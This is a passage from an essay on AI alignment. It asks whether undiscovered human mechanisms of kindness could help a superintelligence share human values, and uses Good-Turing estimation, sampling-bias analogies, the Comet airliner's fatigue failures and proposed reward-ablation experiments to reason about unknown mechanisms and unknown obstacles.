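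The method estimates the chance of seeing something new much more accurately than the number of things not yet seen. The University of Pennsylvania's *Statistical estimation for Large Numbers of Rare Events* tests it by drawing 100 random numbers from 1 to 1,000. In five trials, the estimated chance that the next number would be new was between 84% and 96%, and the true figure was always a little over 90%. But the estimates of how many numbers there were in total ranged from 575 to 2,450.

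All this assumes that the draws are independent and come from a source that doesn't change. Sridharan and Johnson, in an overview of David McAllester and Robert Schapire's paper *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, use the example of drawing coloured balls from an urn and putting each one back. Researchers' answers aren't independent, because researchers read each other's papers. If each of the four unusual mechanisms inspires one follow-up paper, there will be 44 answers, none of them unique. The estimated chance of something new will then fall from 10% to zero, even though nobody has learned anything about the unlisted mechanisms.

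Researchers can also make the estimate too high. Journals reward originality, so researchers have a reason to present a familiar mechanism under a new name. Even honest researchers might disagree about whether guilt and shame are two mechanisms or one.

A more basic problem is that the formula predicts only what researchers will name next. A mechanism that nobody can currently think of has no chance of being the next answer, so it adds nothing to the missing 10%, however important it is. The formula also gives no information about whether the missing mechanisms would scale.

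Sampling kind acts instead of researchers might help. Someone could choose 200 acts at random and try to find the cause of each. The acts would be closer to independent, and causes that turned up only once would give a rough idea of how often kind acts have unlisted causes. But this would require a reliable way to tell why a person did something, and people's own explanations often aren't reliable. Even a perfect survey would include only people with human abilities and power.

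### Could the unknown mechanisms scale better than the known ones?

Anyone who hopes that an unidentified mechanism will scale more easily than the known ones needs a reason to think it would be different. One possible reason is that the mechanisms people have noticed are a biased sample.

Stars are an example of this. Roughly three-quarters of the stars in our galaxy are red dwarfs, and none of them is bright enough for most people to see without a telescope. Most of the stars visible to the naked eye give off much more light than a typical star, so if you judged all stars by them, you would greatly overestimate how much light a typical star gives off. Astronomers can correct for this bias because they know that brighter stars are easier to see.

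People may similarly have noticed the mechanisms of kindness that are visible from outside. They can see without any neuroscience that neighbours return favours, and that people behave better when they might get caught. These mechanisms depend on other people being able to respond, so they work badly when one side becomes far more powerful. A mechanism inside the brain could be harder to notice and depend less on who has power.

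Suppose there are ten mechanisms that depend on circumstances and ten that depend on how the mind works. People have noticed 80% of the first group, of which 5% scale, and 20% of the second, of which 30% scale. The list then has eight from the first group and two from the second, so the average share that scale is

$$\frac{8 \times 0.05 + 2 \times 0.30}{10} = 10\%.$$

Among the unlisted ones it is

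$$\frac{2 \times 0.05 + 8 \times 0.30}{10} = 25\%.$$

In this example the unknown mechanisms are two and a half times as likely to scale as the known ones.

But the bias could just as easily go the other way. People might be quickest to notice the mechanisms that work in the widest range of conditions, because those are active in more people and situations. Parental love, for example, appears in every society and is hard to miss. The unlisted mechanisms would then tend to be weak ones, or ones that work only in special circumstances. If robust and fragile mechanisms are equally common, and people have noticed 80% of the robust ones and 20% of the fragile ones, the result reverses when 30% of robust mechanisms and 5% of fragile ones scale. In that case, 25% of the listed mechanisms scale, compared with 10% of the unlisted ones.

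Both stories are plausible, and nobody has good evidence about which bias is stronger. John Stuart Mill thought there were probably a thousand hypotheses that "for want of anything analogous in our experience, our minds are unfitted to conceive". Some mechanisms may be just as hard to conceive, but that doesn't make them work better in a superintelligence. Without better evidence, it seems reasonable to expect unlisted mechanisms to scale about as often as listed ones, but to be much less sure of the rate for unlisted ones.

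### Unknown obstacles and unknown sources of capability

The list of things that could go wrong is also incomplete. The Comet, which in 1952 became the first jet airliner to carry passengers, had a flaw its designers missed. It flew much higher than earlier airliners, so its cabin had to be pressurized more, which stretched the metal on every flight. Small cracks grew until two of the aircraft broke up in the air in 1954. The designers had tested for metal fatigue, but an earlier high-pressure test had accidentally strengthened the section they used, so it lasted far longer than the cabins of the aircraft in service.

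A method for giving an AI system human-like values could have a similar weakness that appears only in systems more capable than any yet tested. The formula for a failed search applies here too. Suppose a proposal has a 50% chance of containing a fatal flaw, and critics would find such a flaw only 20% of the time. If they find nothing, there is still a 44% chance that it has one. Someone who thinks earlier researchers were too confused about value formation to find a scalable mechanism has little reason to be reassured when the same researchers fail to find an obstacle.

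A forecast that includes unidentified mechanisms but leaves out unidentified obstacles will be too optimistic. Nobody knows the real figures, but suppose there are three unidentified mechanisms, each with an independent 20% chance of scaling. The chance that at least one scales is then 49%. If there is also a 50% chance of an unidentified obstacle that would defeat all of them, such as some way in which any very capable learner loses the values it started with, the chance falls to about 24%.

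Whether or not people expect AI to level off near human ability, they have to allow for mechanisms nobody has identified. Brains learn from less data than AI systems do, which may be a sign that brains use a process that would make machines far more capable if somebody identified it. There may also be a limit on AI that nobody has noticed, perhaps because no system has come close enough to reach it.

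Researchers are more likely to find the unknown sources of capability before the unknown sources of values, because skill is much easier to test. A company can find out within weeks whether a new training method raises a model's score, and can make money from a method that does. So even if there are as many undiscovered mechanisms for values as for capability, developers could easily build a superintelligence before anyone finds the mechanisms needed to make it kind.

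### Removing parts and rebuilding them

In 1912 the biochemist Frederick Gowland Hopkins published experiments in which he fed young rats on purified protein, starch, sugar, fat and mineral salts. These were supposed to be everything an animal needs, but the rats soon stopped growing. When he added a little milk each day, they grew. Hopkins couldn't say what was in the milk, but he had shown that the rats needed something missing from the list of nutrients. We now know that they needed vitamins.

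Researchers could look for missing causes of kindness in the same way, by building the known parts into a trained system and seeing what it fails to do. They might train small networks in a simulated world that also contains weaker characters, who can't repay help or punish harm. One reward could imitate sympathy by responding to the network's own guess about how a character feels. Another could imitate approval by responding to praise from onlookers. The researchers would train one version with both rewards, one with neither, and one with each reward alone, and then measure how often each version helps when nobody is watching. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

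| | With the approval reward | Without the approval reward |
|---|---|---|
| With the sympathy reward | 80% | 75% |
| Without the sympathy reward | 40% | 10% |

Removing only the approval reward would reduce helping by just five percentage points, but without the sympathy reward, approval makes a difference of 30 points. If the researchers tested only the first case, they might conclude that approval hardly matters. One part can make another seem unimportant, so the researchers need to remove parts in combination as well as one at a time.

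The networks with neither reward still help 10% of the time. That could be an accident of how the simulated world works, or it could have a cause that nobody has listed. If people in a similar situation helped 95% of the time, the gap between 80% and 95% would suggest that the human process has another part. Measuring this gap is more useful than counting named mechanisms, because it shows how much behaviour the known parts fail to explain.

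Switching small groups of neurons on and off in mice could show whether a reward that works in a network has a counterpart in an animal's brain. Experimenters can't remove parts of a person's upbringing to see what happens, but finding a counterpart in mice would be a reason to think that people might have one too. Even without a counterpart, the reward might be useful, since an AI system needn't become kind in the same way as a person.

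To learn about scaling, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with networks ten, a hundred and a thousand times larger, and give some of them more power over the other characters. If the effect of approval shrank with each increase while the effect of sympathy stayed the same, developers would know to rely less on approval. The researchers should also change the details of the simulated world, because a result that depends on one particular world may come from the same kind of accident that misled the Comet's designers.

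Good experimental results would make hidden flaws less likely, but only flaws that the experiments could have revealed. If a proposal has a 50% chance of containing a fatal flaw, and the experiments would expose it 70% of the time, passing them reduces the chance to 23%. If the flaw appears only in systems far more capable than the largest network in the experiments, the probability of exposing it is close to zero, and the chance that the proposal contains it stays at almost 50%.
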